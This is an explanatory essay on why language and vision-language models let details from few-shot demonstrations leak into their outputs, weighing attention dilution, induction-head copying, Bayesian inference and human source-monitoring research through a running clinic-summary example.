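Attention takes place in components called heads. At each step, a head gives every earlier item a score for how relevant it is, and a function called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of item *i* = exp(s*ᵢ* / T) ÷ Σ*ⱼ* exp(s*ⱼ* / T)

Here s is an item's score, and the temperature T controls how much of the weight goes to the highest-scoring items. The head's output is the weighted average of the items' contents.

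Suppose that one item in the current note has the information the model needs and scores 4, while each of *n* items in the demonstrations scores 2. With a temperature of 1, the weight of the relevant item is

e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + *n*e²) = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.135*n*)

| Demonstration items | Weight of the relevant item | Weight of all demonstration items together | Weight of each demonstration item |
|---|---|---|---|
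| 4 | 65% | 35% | 8.8% |
| 8 | 48% | 52% | 6.5% |
| 16 | 32% | 68% | 4.3% |
| 32 | 19% | 81% | 2.5% |

The relevant item has the highest score throughout, but with 32 demonstration items it supplies less than a fifth of the head's output. Each demonstration item also loses weight as more are added, so if dilution causes leakage, any one planted detail should leak less often, even if the total number of leaks rises. Details that many demonstrations share should leak most, because those demonstrations' contributions to the average add up.

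In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that attention must eventually spread out like this if the scores stay within fixed limits. If the highest and lowest scores differ by δ, no item out of N can have a weight above e^(δ/T) ÷ N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. They also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head focused sharply on the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread out as they repeatedly doubled the set size.

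How soon this matters depends on δ. When Veličković and colleagues gave two of Google's early Gemma models about 4,000 tokens of code, δ averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one. With a gap of 5.7 instead of the 2 in the example, the relevant item would keep 90% of the weight against 32 demonstration items. But real prompts can contain thousands of tokens, and against 4,000 it would keep only 7%, even if all the others had the lowest possible score. δ also varies greatly between heads. The largest in the smaller model was 14.8, enough for one item to keep over 99% of the weight against 4,000 others.

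*Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners* (2024) reports that average attention to the current input falls as demonstrations are added, and argues that this is why some models perform worse with many demonstrations. *MateICL* (2025) summarises the theory behind this using a simplified version of attention without the softmax. In this version, an attention head's output is the sum of a term from the current input and a term from the demonstrations, and adding demonstrations changes only the second term. Neither finding shows that the lost attention leads to leaks, since a model that attends less to the current input could draw on material from its training instead of the demonstrations.

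A model can compensate by making its attention sharper. In the example, the relevant item would keep its 65% against 32 demonstration items if its lead over them grew from 2 to 4.1. In general, the lead divided by the temperature has to grow with the logarithm of the number of items. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, illustrates this with a small network trained on the card game SET, which had to find two cards on a table that formed a set with a third. With a temperature tuned for 8 cards, the network made mistakes once there were 48. When Mohsenvand lowered the temperature in line with the logarithm of the number of pairs, the network was right on every deal tested, with up to 364 cards.

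In another of Mohsenvand's tests, a network trained to find the highest-priority item in sets of at most 16 had its accuracy fall to 42% on sets of 4,096. When Mohsenvand changed only how the network used its scores, so that it ignored all but the best matches, the same weights gave the right answer at least 99.96% of the time. The network had learned the right comparisons, but its accuracy fell because it averaged in the weaker matches too.

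Designers of larger models have tried less drastic versions of this. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tables of data, lists several. One multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the context length and by a factor that each head learns. In the example, if this scaling left the scores unchanged with four demonstration items, the relevant item's weight would rise to 71% with 32 demonstration items instead of falling to 19%. The YaRN method also adjusts the temperature to the context length, while Selective Attention adjusts it to what the head is searching for at that moment. *Learning to Focus* (2025) reports that setting or learning a suitable temperature improved in-context learning and helped models retrieve information from long prompts.

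Sharper attention helps only if the right item has the highest score. Veličković and colleagues warn that setting a trained model's temperature to zero can make it less accurate, because the wrong item sometimes scores highest. In the clinic's case there is no right item, since the man's note doesn't mention allergies, but the attention weights still have to add up to 1. They can go to something harmless. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, note that attention sometimes rests on unimportant tokens such as the marker at the start of a prompt. But if the woman's penicillin allergy is the best match, sharper attention will increase its weight. Dilution therefore better explains why a summary would miss a fact in the current note than why it would fill a gap with someone else's allergy.

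### Circuits that copy

Copying is a more direct route for the penicillin. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier match to the present text and raises the probability of whatever came next. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, describe the circuit in three steps, which would work like this in the clinic's prompt:

1. As the model reads the prompt, a head in an earlier layer records at each token which token came just before it. The word "allergic" in the second demonstration therefore carries a record of the semicolon before it.
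2. When the model has just written a semicolon, the induction head gives high weight to tokens that carry a record of a semicolon.
3. The head raises the probability that the model will write one of those tokens next.

Matching a single token would not be enough to determine the next word here, because the demonstrations' summaries contain six semicolons with several different words after them. Şahin and colleagues mention versions of the circuit that match longer sequences. The man's summary has reached "four days;", and only the woman's demonstration has "days" before a semicolon. The next word there is "allergic", and the same steps then lead to "to" and "penicillin". If the man had been ill for one day, his summary would have matched those of patients with no known allergies.

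Copying from earlier text helps a language model predict the next token. Şahin and colleagues found that they could predict 31.7% of the tokens in their training text by finding an earlier occurrence of the preceding token and copying what followed. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads, the attention heads that do this copying, also drive much of in-context learning. Part of the evidence is that they form at the point in training when models suddenly get better at using earlier text.

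Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested the circuit in models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, then repeated the word from the middle of the list. Instruction-trained versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma gave the highest probability to the word that had followed it in the list, though Llama showed little sign of this.

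Disabling the strongest induction heads reduced the effect. Mistral gave the following word a probability of 4.3% with one head disabled and 1.4% with 100 disabled. Qwen's probability fell from 0.42% to 0.02%. Disabling random heads usually raised the probability. These probabilities are all small, but one repeated word in a random list is weak evidence about what should come next, whereas in the clinic's prompt a whole phrase matches.

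Models can also copy a meaning without copying the words. Feucht and colleagues found separate heads for copying tokens and copying meanings in four models. Token heads attend to the next token to be copied, while concept heads attend to the end of a multi-token word, where the model tends to store the word's meaning. The researchers disabled each kind in turn by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages on unrelated text, and had the models continue lists of words.

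Without the strongest token heads, the models could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words and give synonyms. Disabling the concept heads made them worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but they could still copy exactly. The division was clear in three models and less clear in Pythia, the fourth. When Llama 2 had to repeat a sentence with 32 token heads disabled, it paraphrased instead. Llama 3 rewrote a short computer program in a different but equivalent form.

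A leaked allergy could therefore appear as "cannot take penicillin", or in French if the summary is in French. A search for the demonstration's exact words would miss it, and blocking exact copying would not necessarily stop it. But concept heads don't obviously explain why a model names eucalyptus leaves when its prompt mentions koalas, because eucalyptus is a related idea rather than the same one.

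If copying is the main cause of leaks, a detail that occurs in only one demonstration can leak, provided the text around it resembles what the model is writing. Adding demonstrations would then matter mostly because it makes a close match more likely. If 5% of the clinic's patients have a chest infection, three random demonstrations have a 14% chance of including at least one such patient, and thirty have a 79% chance. Deliberately choosing similar patients would have much the same effect without adding demonstrations. This explanation fits the captioning experiment in which a model borrowed more from false captions when their photographs resembled the current one.

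### Learning the task without the details

A model can learn from demonstrations without copying from them. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo", which isn't in the prompt. Research that Rostami summarises suggests how this can work. Hendel and colleagues found in 2023 that a model compresses the task shown in its demonstrations into a task vector, a single list of numbers in its internal state. Todd and colleagues found similar function vectors, which can make the model perform the task when researchers transplant them into a different prompt. A vector for "give the capital" could produce "Cairo" even if the prompt didn't contain Athens or Beijing.

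Demonstrations would rarely leak if models worked only in this way, though a vector could still contain some of their details. Rostami calculates one by subtracting the model's internal state without demonstrations from its state with them, so the vector could include anything that the demonstrations changed. If all of them mention penicillin, the vector could retain some trace of it.

Şahin and colleagues tested whether models can learn tasks from demonstrations if their training discourages copying. They trained two models with a billion weights each from scratch on the same text. One was trained normally, while the other, called HAPAX, was not rewarded for predicting tokens that it could have copied from after an earlier matching pair. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the HAPAX model. A third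 model, whose training excluded the same number of randomly chosen tokens from the reward, scored 93.5%, so the difference came from which tokens were excluded.

The researchers then tested both models on 34 tasks where the model should produce the answer itself, such as translating words, with five demonstrations each. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in a demonstration anyway. In a second version of the test, they excluded the right answer from the demonstrations.

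| Model and tasks | Right answer may appear in the demonstrations | Right answer never appears there |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all 34 tasks | 20.6% | 15.1% |
| HAPAX, all 34 tasks | 19.5% | 22.1% |
| Ordinary, three tasks with whole sentences | 39.2% | 4.7% |
| HAPAX, three tasks with whole sentences | 9.4% | 18.1% |

The ordinary model relied heavily on seeing the right answer in the demonstrations. On the three sentence tasks, nearly all its success disappeared when that answer was missing. The HAPAX model did better overall when the answer was missing, and its function-vector heads still developed and mattered for these tasks. Learning a task from demonstrations and copying their content are therefore at least partly separate abilities, so a model could in principle keep one and lose much of the other.

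However, HAPAX seems to have learned to avoid repetition, which goes beyond losing the tendency to copy. It did worse when the right answer was visible than when it wasn't, and six of its ten strongest matching heads lowered the probability of the token they had matched. Avoiding repetition would be a serious flaw in the clinic's model, which has to copy the man's age and diagnosis from his note. Among the tasks where the answer was in the prompt and the two models differed clearly, HAPAX was worse at nearly all. The models were also small and got most answers wrong, although a pair with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends.

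### When a wrong detail is a reasonable guess

Demonstrations also provide evidence of what the next input is likely to be. If 32 holiday photographs in a row show the same family's dog, a brown blur in the next one is probably the dog. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference, the updating of a prior belief in proportion to the evidence.

Suppose that a learner has no idea how common dogs are in a collection and treats every proportion θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* photographs that all include a dog, the probability of a dog in the next one is

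∫θⁿ⁺¹dθ ÷ ∫θⁿdθ = (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. That is 5/6 after four photographs and 33/34 after 32, or odds of *n* + 1 to 1 in favour of a dog.

The learner then looks at the new photograph, which shows an apparently empty kitchen. Suppose this view is 20 times more likely if there is no dog than if there is one. The odds in favour of a dog become (*n* + 1) to 20. After four demonstrations the odds are 5 to 20, so the learner assigns a 20% probability to a dog. After 32 they are 33 to 20, or 62%, so the learner reports a dog it can't see.

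By contrast, a detail that appears in only one demonstration becomes less probable as demonstrations are added. If one of the *n* photographs includes an umbrella, the same reasoning gives a probability of 2 ÷ (*n* + 2) that the new photograph includes one, before the learner looks at it. The table assumes evidence of 20 to 1 against each object.

| Demonstrations | Belief in a dog that appeared in all of them | Belief in an umbrella that appeared in one |
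|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 2.4% |
| 8 | 31% | 1.2% |
| 16 | 46% | 0.6% |
| 32 | 62% | 0.3% |

So reasonable inference can explain why shared details leak more as demonstrations are added, but not why unshared details would. In the clinic's prompt, only one patient in three was allergic to penicillin, and adding varied patients should make a reasonable learner less likely to mention the allergy. The calculation also depends on how clear the current input is. If the evidence were 1,000 to 1 against a dog, the belief that it was a dog would be only 3% even after 32 demonstrations.

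Whether the guess is an error depends on how the developer chose the demonstrations. If they are a fair sample of the photographs the model will see, a learner that gives its guess a 62% probability should be right about 62% of the time. But if the developer picked 32 dog photographs to illustrate a style of caption, the demonstrations misrepresent how common dogs are. Either way, a medical summary should not contain such a guess, because its readers expect it to report what is in the note.

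Şahin and colleagues' results on the sentence tasks fit this explanation as well as they fit copying. If five answers come from a short list, the sixth probably does too, and a model that favours the answers it has seen will often be right. The 83% copy rate that Rostami found in Qwen2-VL-2B after one demonstration is harder to explain as reasonable inference. A learner that started with no preference among the four classes would consider the class it had just seen only twice as likely as each of the others. The model could classify the photographs well without demonstrations, so the photographs should still have determined its answer in nearly every case.

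A copying circuit fits the results better than dilution does. With one demonstration, the prompt contains only one label in the place where an answer goes. With more, the model has several such labels to copy from, which would explain why the copy rate then fell. The first demonstration also caused 86% to 100% of the total loss of accuracy in the three models that kept giving valid labels, whereas dilution should lower accuracy gradually. The two SmolVLM models, whose answers became increasingly garbled, lost almost no accuracy after one demonstration and then declined slowly, which looks more like a problem with long prompts. Rostami didn't examine individual attention heads, so the copying explanation remains an inference from the models' answers.

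### Repairing a vision-language model

Rostami tested which part of a vision-language model goes wrong. The images showed simple shapes, such as circles and squares, labelled with arbitrary words, so the model had to learn the labels from the demonstrations. Qwen2-VL-2B could barely do this, scoring 0.39 with 16 demonstrations when guessing would score 0.25.

Rostami froze the model and trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, in one part of the model at a time: the connector between the image encoder and the language model, or the early, middle or late third of the language model's layers. Rostami then repeated the experiment with photographs from four classes.

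| Location of the adapter | Accuracy on shapes | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Connector | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Early layers | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Middle layers | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Late layers | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The early and late adapters were almost the same size, so their location must account for most of the difference. The model with the connector adapter hadn't just memorised which word went with which shape, since it scored only 0.18 without demonstrations and 0.91 with them. Rostami concludes that the fault lies where the model combines the demonstrations' images with their labels, rather than in the late layers that turn a decision into words.

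The score of 0.08 for the late layers is odd. Rostami says that this adapter strengthened the model's habit of copying the latest label, but a model that always did so would be right about a quarter of the time. The training target may partly explain the score. In Rostami's equations the target is the arbitrary label, but in the description of the procedure it is the true name of the class. A model that answered with the true name, such as "circle", would score zero on this test even if it had recognised the shape.

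Next, Rostami trained a single adapter across the connector and the early and middle layers, using only the shapes, and tested it on other images without further training. Accuracy rose to 0.99 on the shapes. On images that were new to the adapter, it rose from 0.34 to 0.71 for photographs and from 0.18 to 0.60 for pictures of clothing. The adapter seems to have taught the model a general way of using labelled demonstrations. An adapter trained only in the late layers scored 0.00 on the shapes, 0.31 on the photographs and 0.37 on the clothing.

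An adapter without the connector did just as well (1.00, 0.72 and 0.58). The improvement also carried over to new images in two other small models, though less strongly. In InternVL3-2B, accuracy on photographs rose only from 0.22 to 0.36. Rostami also tried to cause the failure in a healthy model by interfering with the same layers, but the effect was weak. The adapter experiments are therefore better evidence of where a repair works than of what makes some models resistant.

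Qwen2-VL-2B performed close to chance when given a task vector instead of an adapter. Rostami attributes this to the model not having inferred the rule, since a vector can only reuse a computation the model already performs. All these tests measured whether the model chose the right label, so a repaired model might still mention a dog from one of the examples when describing an empty kitchen.

In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, Wang and Li (2026) place the problem somewhat later. They gave models the same puzzle as text and as an image. The model had to name the feature of the odd one out, and the demonstrations showed whether to judge by shape or by colour. Without demonstrations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 38.8% with text and 45.2% with images. With four demonstrations, it scored 88.4% with text but only 63.6% with images. The gap was smaller in the larger Qwen model, at 80.5%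 against 76.1%.

Wang and Li then traced the models' attention. In the middle layers, the demonstrations' labels attended to the correct objects in their images, even when the model gave a wrong answer. But the position where the model would write its answer barely attended to the demonstrations there. It did so only in later layers, where the rule was no longer clearly represented. In Wang and Li's account, the model works out the rule but fails to apply it to the current image.

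Their evidence for the cause is mixed. When they made the models attend equally to every part of the images, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy fell to about its level without demonstrations, as they expected. The largest Gemma model's accuracy fell to zero, which suggests that the intervention disrupted more than the use of demonstrations. They also tried to carry the rule forward by adding the middle layers' attention pattern to the later layers. If the missing connection were the main problem, this should have raised accuracy a lot, but the gain was never much more than one percentage point.

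The two accounts are compatible if Rostami's adapter makes the rule available early enough for the rest of the model to use it. The models also differ, since Qwen2-VL-2B could hardly learn a new rule, while Wang and Li's models often could. In both cases, though, part of the problem is that the demonstrations' rule has too little influence. In one of Wang and Li's examples, the demonstrations showed that the answer should be a colour, and the right answer was "gray", but the model answered "star", the odd shape in the current image. This error is nearly the opposite of leakage, because the wrong answer came from the current input.

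Park and colleagues' explanation applies more directly to leaked content. The tokens of all the images in a prompt pass through the same attention steps, which can mix the contents of one image into the model's representation of another. That would explain why, in their tulip example, the model's answer included flowers from the other photograph even though the prompt contained no demonstrations.

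## Is leakage really a source-monitoring failure?

Copying, diluted attention and reasonable inference could each put another patient's allergy into the man's summary, and the result would look just like a doctor mixing up who said what. Researchers increasingly describe such errors in terms borrowed from human memory. Some have tested whether models can tell where information came from, but their tests used sources such as a user and the model itself, or an image and a caption, rather than a demonstration and the current input.

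### Terms borrowed from psychology

Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, objected to the word "hallucination" because in people it means perceiving something that isn't there. They suggested six terms from psychology instead, including source amnesia, in which a person remembers a fact but not where it came from. In their example, Meta's LLaMA-2 7B described detritivores (animals that eat dead matter), then invented an article when the user asked for a citation. The description came from training, which doesn't normally record which text each fact came from, so the model probably never had a source to forget.

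Suggestibility, another of the six terms, is closer to leakage because it covers false information in a prompt that reappears in the answer. But the clinic's demonstrations are accurate, and the summary is wrong only because it attributes the woman's allergy to someone else. Berberette and colleagues offer their terms as metaphors that could help people find remedies, which doesn't require the underlying processes to be the same.

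Chauvet (2024), in *Memory Traces*, repeated a 1975 memory experiment by the psychologists Endel Tulving and Michael Watkins. A small model, Mistral 7B, had to memorise 16 words, each presented with an associated word or a rhyme, and then recall them from new cues. For words learned with an associate, associated cues worked 49% of the time, about as often as in people (52%). Rhyming cues worked 11% of the time, compared with 45% in people. Many of the model's wrong answers were words strongly associated with the cue but not on the list.

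Chauvet suggests that the model has little or no ability to identify the source of what it remembers. That conclusion goes beyond the experiment, because the model was never asked for a source. The poor results with rhymes may also simply reflect trouble with rhyming, since a language model got the rhyming cues wrong and Chauvet had to take them from a pronouncing dictionary instead.

A conversation with GPT-5.2 in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) fits the human term better. The user asked about "Cash for Clunkers", a US programme that paid people to trade in old cars, and linked to a paper that the model couldn't open, so it wrote an analysis from other sources. When the user later gave a link to the paper, by Mian and Sufi, GPT-5.2 credited it to Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer, who had written a different paper on the subject that the model had probably drawn on earlier. The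 names were real and relevant but belonged to another paper, just as the penicillin allergy belonged to another patient.

### Telling a user's words from the model's own

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested source judgements directly in six open models, using pairs of related words. Four of the models were versions of Google's Gemma 3 and two were Meta's Llama models. For some pairs, the model received both words and had to repeat the second. For others, it received only the first and had to generate the second. It then had to label the second word as its own or the user's.

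When the question came immediately, all six models correctly identified their own words every time. Their accuracy on the user's words ranged from 48% to 100%, and misreading the word was the best predictor of an error. If the user supplied "blanket" and the model wrote "pillow", it might then label the word as its own, which counted as wrong even though the model had produced "pillow".

Misreading doesn't explain every error. When the smallest model, Gemma 3 12B, did the whole task in one reply, it repeated only 53 of 144 supplied words correctly, but it identified the source of all 53. When the task was spread over several turns, it repeated 129 words correctly and identified the source of 53.5% of them, little better than guessing.

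In a second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before answering questions about sources. Accuracy averaged 66% for the user's words and 48% for their own. Ranjan and colleagues see this as consistent with Johnson and Raye's theory that perceived items leave richer sensory detail than imagined ones. But a word in a prompt has no sound or colour, and a preference for answering "the user's" would produce the same gap. Subtracting the wrong "user's" answers from the right ones, as in the earlier example of guessing in memory tests, corrects for that preference.

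| | User's words called the user's | Model's own words called the user's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 61.5% | 14.8 points |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 43.3% | 13.2 points |

On average, then, the models could barely tell the two sources apart. Telling them after each answer whether they were right removed their preference for answering "the user's" but didn't help them distinguish the sources. It also made them misread more words.

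The averages hide large differences between models. Ranjan and colleagues also calculated d′, a measure of how well a model distinguishes two sources, separate from any bias toward one answer. Without feedback, d′ was close to zero for most models, but for Llama 3.3 70B it was 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20. A model with no bias and a d′ of 2 would be right 84% of the time. With feedback, Gemma 3 12B scored about −0.95 after 10 pairs, meaning it tended to swap the two sources. This suggests the model had some information about the source but applied it in reverse.

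This experiment tests whether a model can distinguish a user's words from its own. The user supplies both the demonstrations and the current input, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model can tell those apart. It is somewhat closer to the clinic's problem if a developer presents the demonstrations as earlier turns of a chat, because the example summaries then look like the model's own words.

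### Old values in place of new ones

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) studied competition between items in the same prompt. Their models read a long list that repeatedly updated the values of 46 labels, such as "tools" or "landform", and then had to give the latest value for each label. This is like reading that a patient's blood pressure was 120, then 128, then 125, and reporting 125.

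With only a few updates per label, the medium-sized and large models made no mistakes. After that, each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of points. Accuracy fell more slowly in larger models. The tests ended in May 2025, so the exact error rates are out of date.

At first, the wrong answers were mostly values that came just before the latest one. With more updates, they came from further back in the list, and a growing share had never appeared in the prompt. This last kind of error matters for the clinic because adding demonstrations could cause a fabrication that none of them contains, and swapping one drug for another would not reveal the cause.

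Prompt length can't fully explain the decline. In another test, Wang and Sun kept the list the same length and changed only how many labels they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked about two labels, but less than 5% right when asked about all 46. Wang and Sun conclude that the labels compete for a limited capacity, although asking about all 46 also requires a much longer reply.

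Psychologists call this error proactive interference, where earlier learning gets in the way of recalling something newer. People make it too, but Wang and Sun cite evidence that people's accuracy levels off as old values accumulate, whereas the models' accuracy kept falling. It isn't necessarily a source error, because all the blood pressure readings belong to one patient, and someone who reports 128 may have recalled the wrong number without forming any belief about when it was taken. The penicillin error is about whose fact it is rather than which fact is newest.

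### Induction heads and human recall

Copying circuits offer a more detailed comparison with human memory. When people recall a list in any order, one word tends to bring back the words studied near it, especially those that came after it. The contextual maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR, explains this by linking each word to a context that changes gradually as the list goes on:

context after word *i* = ρ × context after word *i* − 1 + β × context that word *i* brings

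Here β controls how quickly the context changes, and ρ keeps its size at 1. If the words are unrelated, ρ² + β² = 1, and two contexts *k* words apart have a similarity of ρᵏ. With β at 0.7, the similarity is 0.71 for neighbouring words, 0.51 for words two apart and 0.36 for words three apart. Recalling a word brings back its context, which then cues the neighbouring words.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) showed that this process has the same basic structure as one type of induction head. Li and colleagues also fitted CMR to attention patterns in 12 language models. For the strongest induction heads, the average squared error was 0.05 to 0.12, compared with about 1 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of adjustable values. Disabling the heads that best matched CMR made most of the models they tested worse at using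 earlier text, though they caution that some other property of those heads could be responsible.

The models' actual predictions look less human. When Bajaj and colleagues repeated a word from a list, the models' predictions rose above the baseline for the next word in the list but stayed near the baseline for words two or three places later. In people, the effect fades gradually. CMR produces strict recall in order when β is 1, and the predictions resemble that extreme more than typical human recall. The results may differ partly because Li and colleagues fitted attention scores before softmax, and softmax can turn a gentle slope into a sharp peak.

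This research concerns what gets retrieved and in what order. Neither CMR nor an induction head as described here includes a judgement about whose fact has been retrieved. The comparison makes it more plausible that "chest infection" could lead both a doctor and a model to "penicillin", but it doesn't explain why neither rejects it.

### Similar conditions, different causes

People and models make more errors under some of the same conditions. People confuse two sources more when they are similar, and OpenFlamingo borrowed more from false captions when the photographs paired with them resembled the current one. People falsely recall "sleep" more often after studying more words associated with it, and Wang and Sun's models made more errors as old values accumulated. A shared theme can also lead both to add details that no example contains. Students drew horns after seeing creatures with fangs,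 and GPT-4o mentioned eucalyptus leaves after reading about koalas.

The parallel does not hold in Ranjan and colleagues' experiment. Their word pairs came from the kind of list that makes people falsely recall a related word, such as "sleep", that wasn't on it. But how closely the words in a pair were related had almost no effect on the models' source accuracy, and the models repeated more closely related pairs slightly more accurately.

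Even where leakage and human source confusion occur under the same conditions, their causes may differ. Any system that finds items by similarity will make more mistakes when similar items are present. A clinic's search software, for example, will return more wrong records for "Smith" than for a rare surname, but that doesn't mean it has anything like human memory.

### The demonstrations are still in the prompt

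A doctor can't replay the morning's consultations, but the model still has every word of the demonstrations when it writes the summary, so it seems odd to call its error a memory failure.

But in Johnson and colleagues' account, people can also make source errors because they don't check the details they have. When students invented words, those who could see the examples borrowed from them as much as those who couldn't. Models can likewise fail to use information in the prompt. Wang and Sun had models state where the answer would be before giving it. The models correctly placed it at the end of the list, but this step didn't make their answers more accurate.

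Something like forgetting could also happen inside the model. If attention passes on the information about penicillin but not which patient it concerns, the model has lost the source at that point, although the prompt still contains it. This could explain the summary, but the experiments so far don't show whether it does.

### Position and ownership

Unlike most human memories, a prompt has source labels. Every token has a position, and the examples may also have headings or tags. A model could therefore use these labels to trace each detail to its exact source.

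But *Mine or Yours?* (Xu, 2026) used two copies of the same model to show that a position is not the same as an owner. Each copy read instructions for choosing a delivery service. For instance, one had to prioritise speed and the other reliability. Only the first copy's instructions mentioned a surcharge on Thursdays. Xu then gave the second copy access to the first's key-value cache, the numbers a model stores for text it has already processed.

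The second copy always gave the right surcharge, so it had received the information. But when Xu asked which priority it had been assigned, it gave its partner's in 49% of answers, with both Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. A model that ignored which priority belonged to which copy would also make this mistake about half the time. The partner's text was clearly labeled as the partner's, but its tokens had the same positions as the second copy's own instructions.

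When Xu moved the partner's text to the positions just before those instructions, the error rate fell to 5% for Qwen but only to 43% for Llama. Qwen also became less likely to identify its partner's priority correctly, so it had not become better at telling whose priority was whose.

The mistake was much rarer with ordinary text. When the partner sent a short message signed with its name, neither model gave the partner's priority as its own. Without a signature, Qwen did so in 15% of answers and Llama never did. A normal few-shot prompt is more like these messages than like a shared cache, so Xu's results suggest that models can often keep track of whose information is whose in ordinary text. A short message about one priority is also easier to keep separate than thirty similar patient notes.

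In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) tested whether models could distinguish what an image showed from what its caption said. They gave 11 models a photograph with a caption that described something else, then asked what was in the image or what was in the caption. Each model's score was how often it described the right source minus how often it described the wrong one, so a perfect model would score 1 and a model that ignored the question would score 0. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored close to 1, while some smaller models scored much lower.

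Hua and colleagues then removed the markers that labelled the image and the caption. Three of the best models could still report what was in the image, but their scores on captions fell to about zero or below. A model can recognise an image without a marker because images are so different from text, but nothing about a short piece of text identifies it as a caption. This partly resembles how people infer a memory's source from its qualities. It is also a problem in the clinic, because a demonstration note and the current note are the same kind of text, so the model has to rely on markers, names and order to tell them apart.

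Hua and colleagues call this a binding problem, meaning that the model has to attach each piece of content to the right role. The term suits leakage well because the summary contains a real allergy and a real patient but joins them wrongly. Unlike "source monitoring", "binding" doesn't imply that the model retrieves the allergy first and judges its origin afterwards.

### Does anything check the source?

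In the human framework, remembering something is separate from deciding where it came from. A language model may have no second step. An induction head can make "penicillin" more probable without any part of the model checking whose allergy it is. We wouldn't say a photocopier fails at source monitoring when it copies text without checking whose it is. Calling leakage a source-monitoring failure is informative only if the model has some ability to track sources and that ability could have prevented the error.

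Some models have information that could support source monitoring. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a simple classifier on three models' internal states to detect whether an answer came mainly from the prompt or from training. It scored up to 0.96 out of 1. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, borrowed the term "reality monitoring" for a related method, which compares a model's internal states with and without a document to detect whether the document was in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.71 to 0.95, while methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text scored about 0.55 to 0.60.

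Yu and colleagues stress that their method can't show which source the model used for a particular answer. A classifier can also find information that the model never uses. Hua and colleagues provide better evidence that a model uses such information. After they altered the internal representations of the image and caption markers, Qwen2.5-VL-32B almost always described the caption when asked about the image, and vice versa. The model was therefore relying on those markers to choose a source.

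In that experiment, however, the question named the source. A request to summarise today's note doesn't ask the model where each allergy came from. The people who offered old ideas as new, but recognised them when asked, made a similar mistake, and psychologists still call it a source-monitoring failure. The term also reasonably applies to a model that can identify the source when asked, as Llama 3.3 often could in Ranjan and colleagues' test. The term explains little about a model that answers at random.

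### What each explanation predicts

Leakage could also be a form of priming, in which meeting a word or idea makes the same or related ones more likely to come up later. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) reviews evidence that this happens in people with words, meanings and sentence structures. Priming can happen without a mistake about a source. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers told a model to keep a word secret while writing something unrelated. The word still influenced the theme of the writing, though the model had no reason to think the word belonged there.

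The model might also be making a reasonable guess from what the demonstrations have in common. These explanations lead to different predictions about the clinic's summaries. The first two rows of the table distinguish a false belief about the source from a failure to check the source.

| Explanation | Details most likely to appear | If asked where the detail came from | If asked to check the current note first |
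|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about the source | One patient's details, especially if the patients are similar | The model names the current note | The error remains |
| Source not checked | One patient's details, especially if the patients are similar | The model names the demonstration | The error usually disappears |
| Priming | Details related to the demonstrations, including some that none of them contains | The model can name the right source, if there is one | False claims may disappear, but the theme still affects the wording |
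| Reasonable inference | Details that most of the demonstrations share | The model says it inferred the detail | The model labels the detail as a guess or leaves it out |

More than one explanation could apply. For example, a copying circuit could produce the errors in the second row, and priming could raise the chance of the first kind of error by making the wrong drug easier to retrieve.

Researchers have only partly tested whether details specific to one demonstration leak as readily as shared ones. OpenFlamingo's "wooden chairs" came from captions that all described one scene, so the detail was not really specific to one demonstration. Qwen2-VL-2B copied the label of its only demonstration more often than reasonable inference would explain, but a label is not that kind of detail. Leakage between people with different names fits both priming and confusion about the source.

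Tests of whether models can name a source have given mixed results. Models did well when the sources were images and captions, but poorly when they had to tell their own words from a user's after a delay. When the information was a partner's priority, their results varied widely depending on how they had received it. None of these tests measured whether models could name the source of a detail that had leaked from a demonstration.

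*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether asking a model directly changes its answer. The researchers altered a vision-language model's internal state to add a concept, such as a pizza, that was absent from the photograph. In their strongest test, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the added object in 87% of its captions. But when asked directly whether the object was in the image, it answered yes for only 12% to 19% of photographs, compared with 7% when nothing had been added. Adding an unrelated concept or random noise raised the rate of yes answers by a similar amount. A model can therefore include an absent object in a description and still answer no when asked whether it is there, which resembles a failure to check the source.

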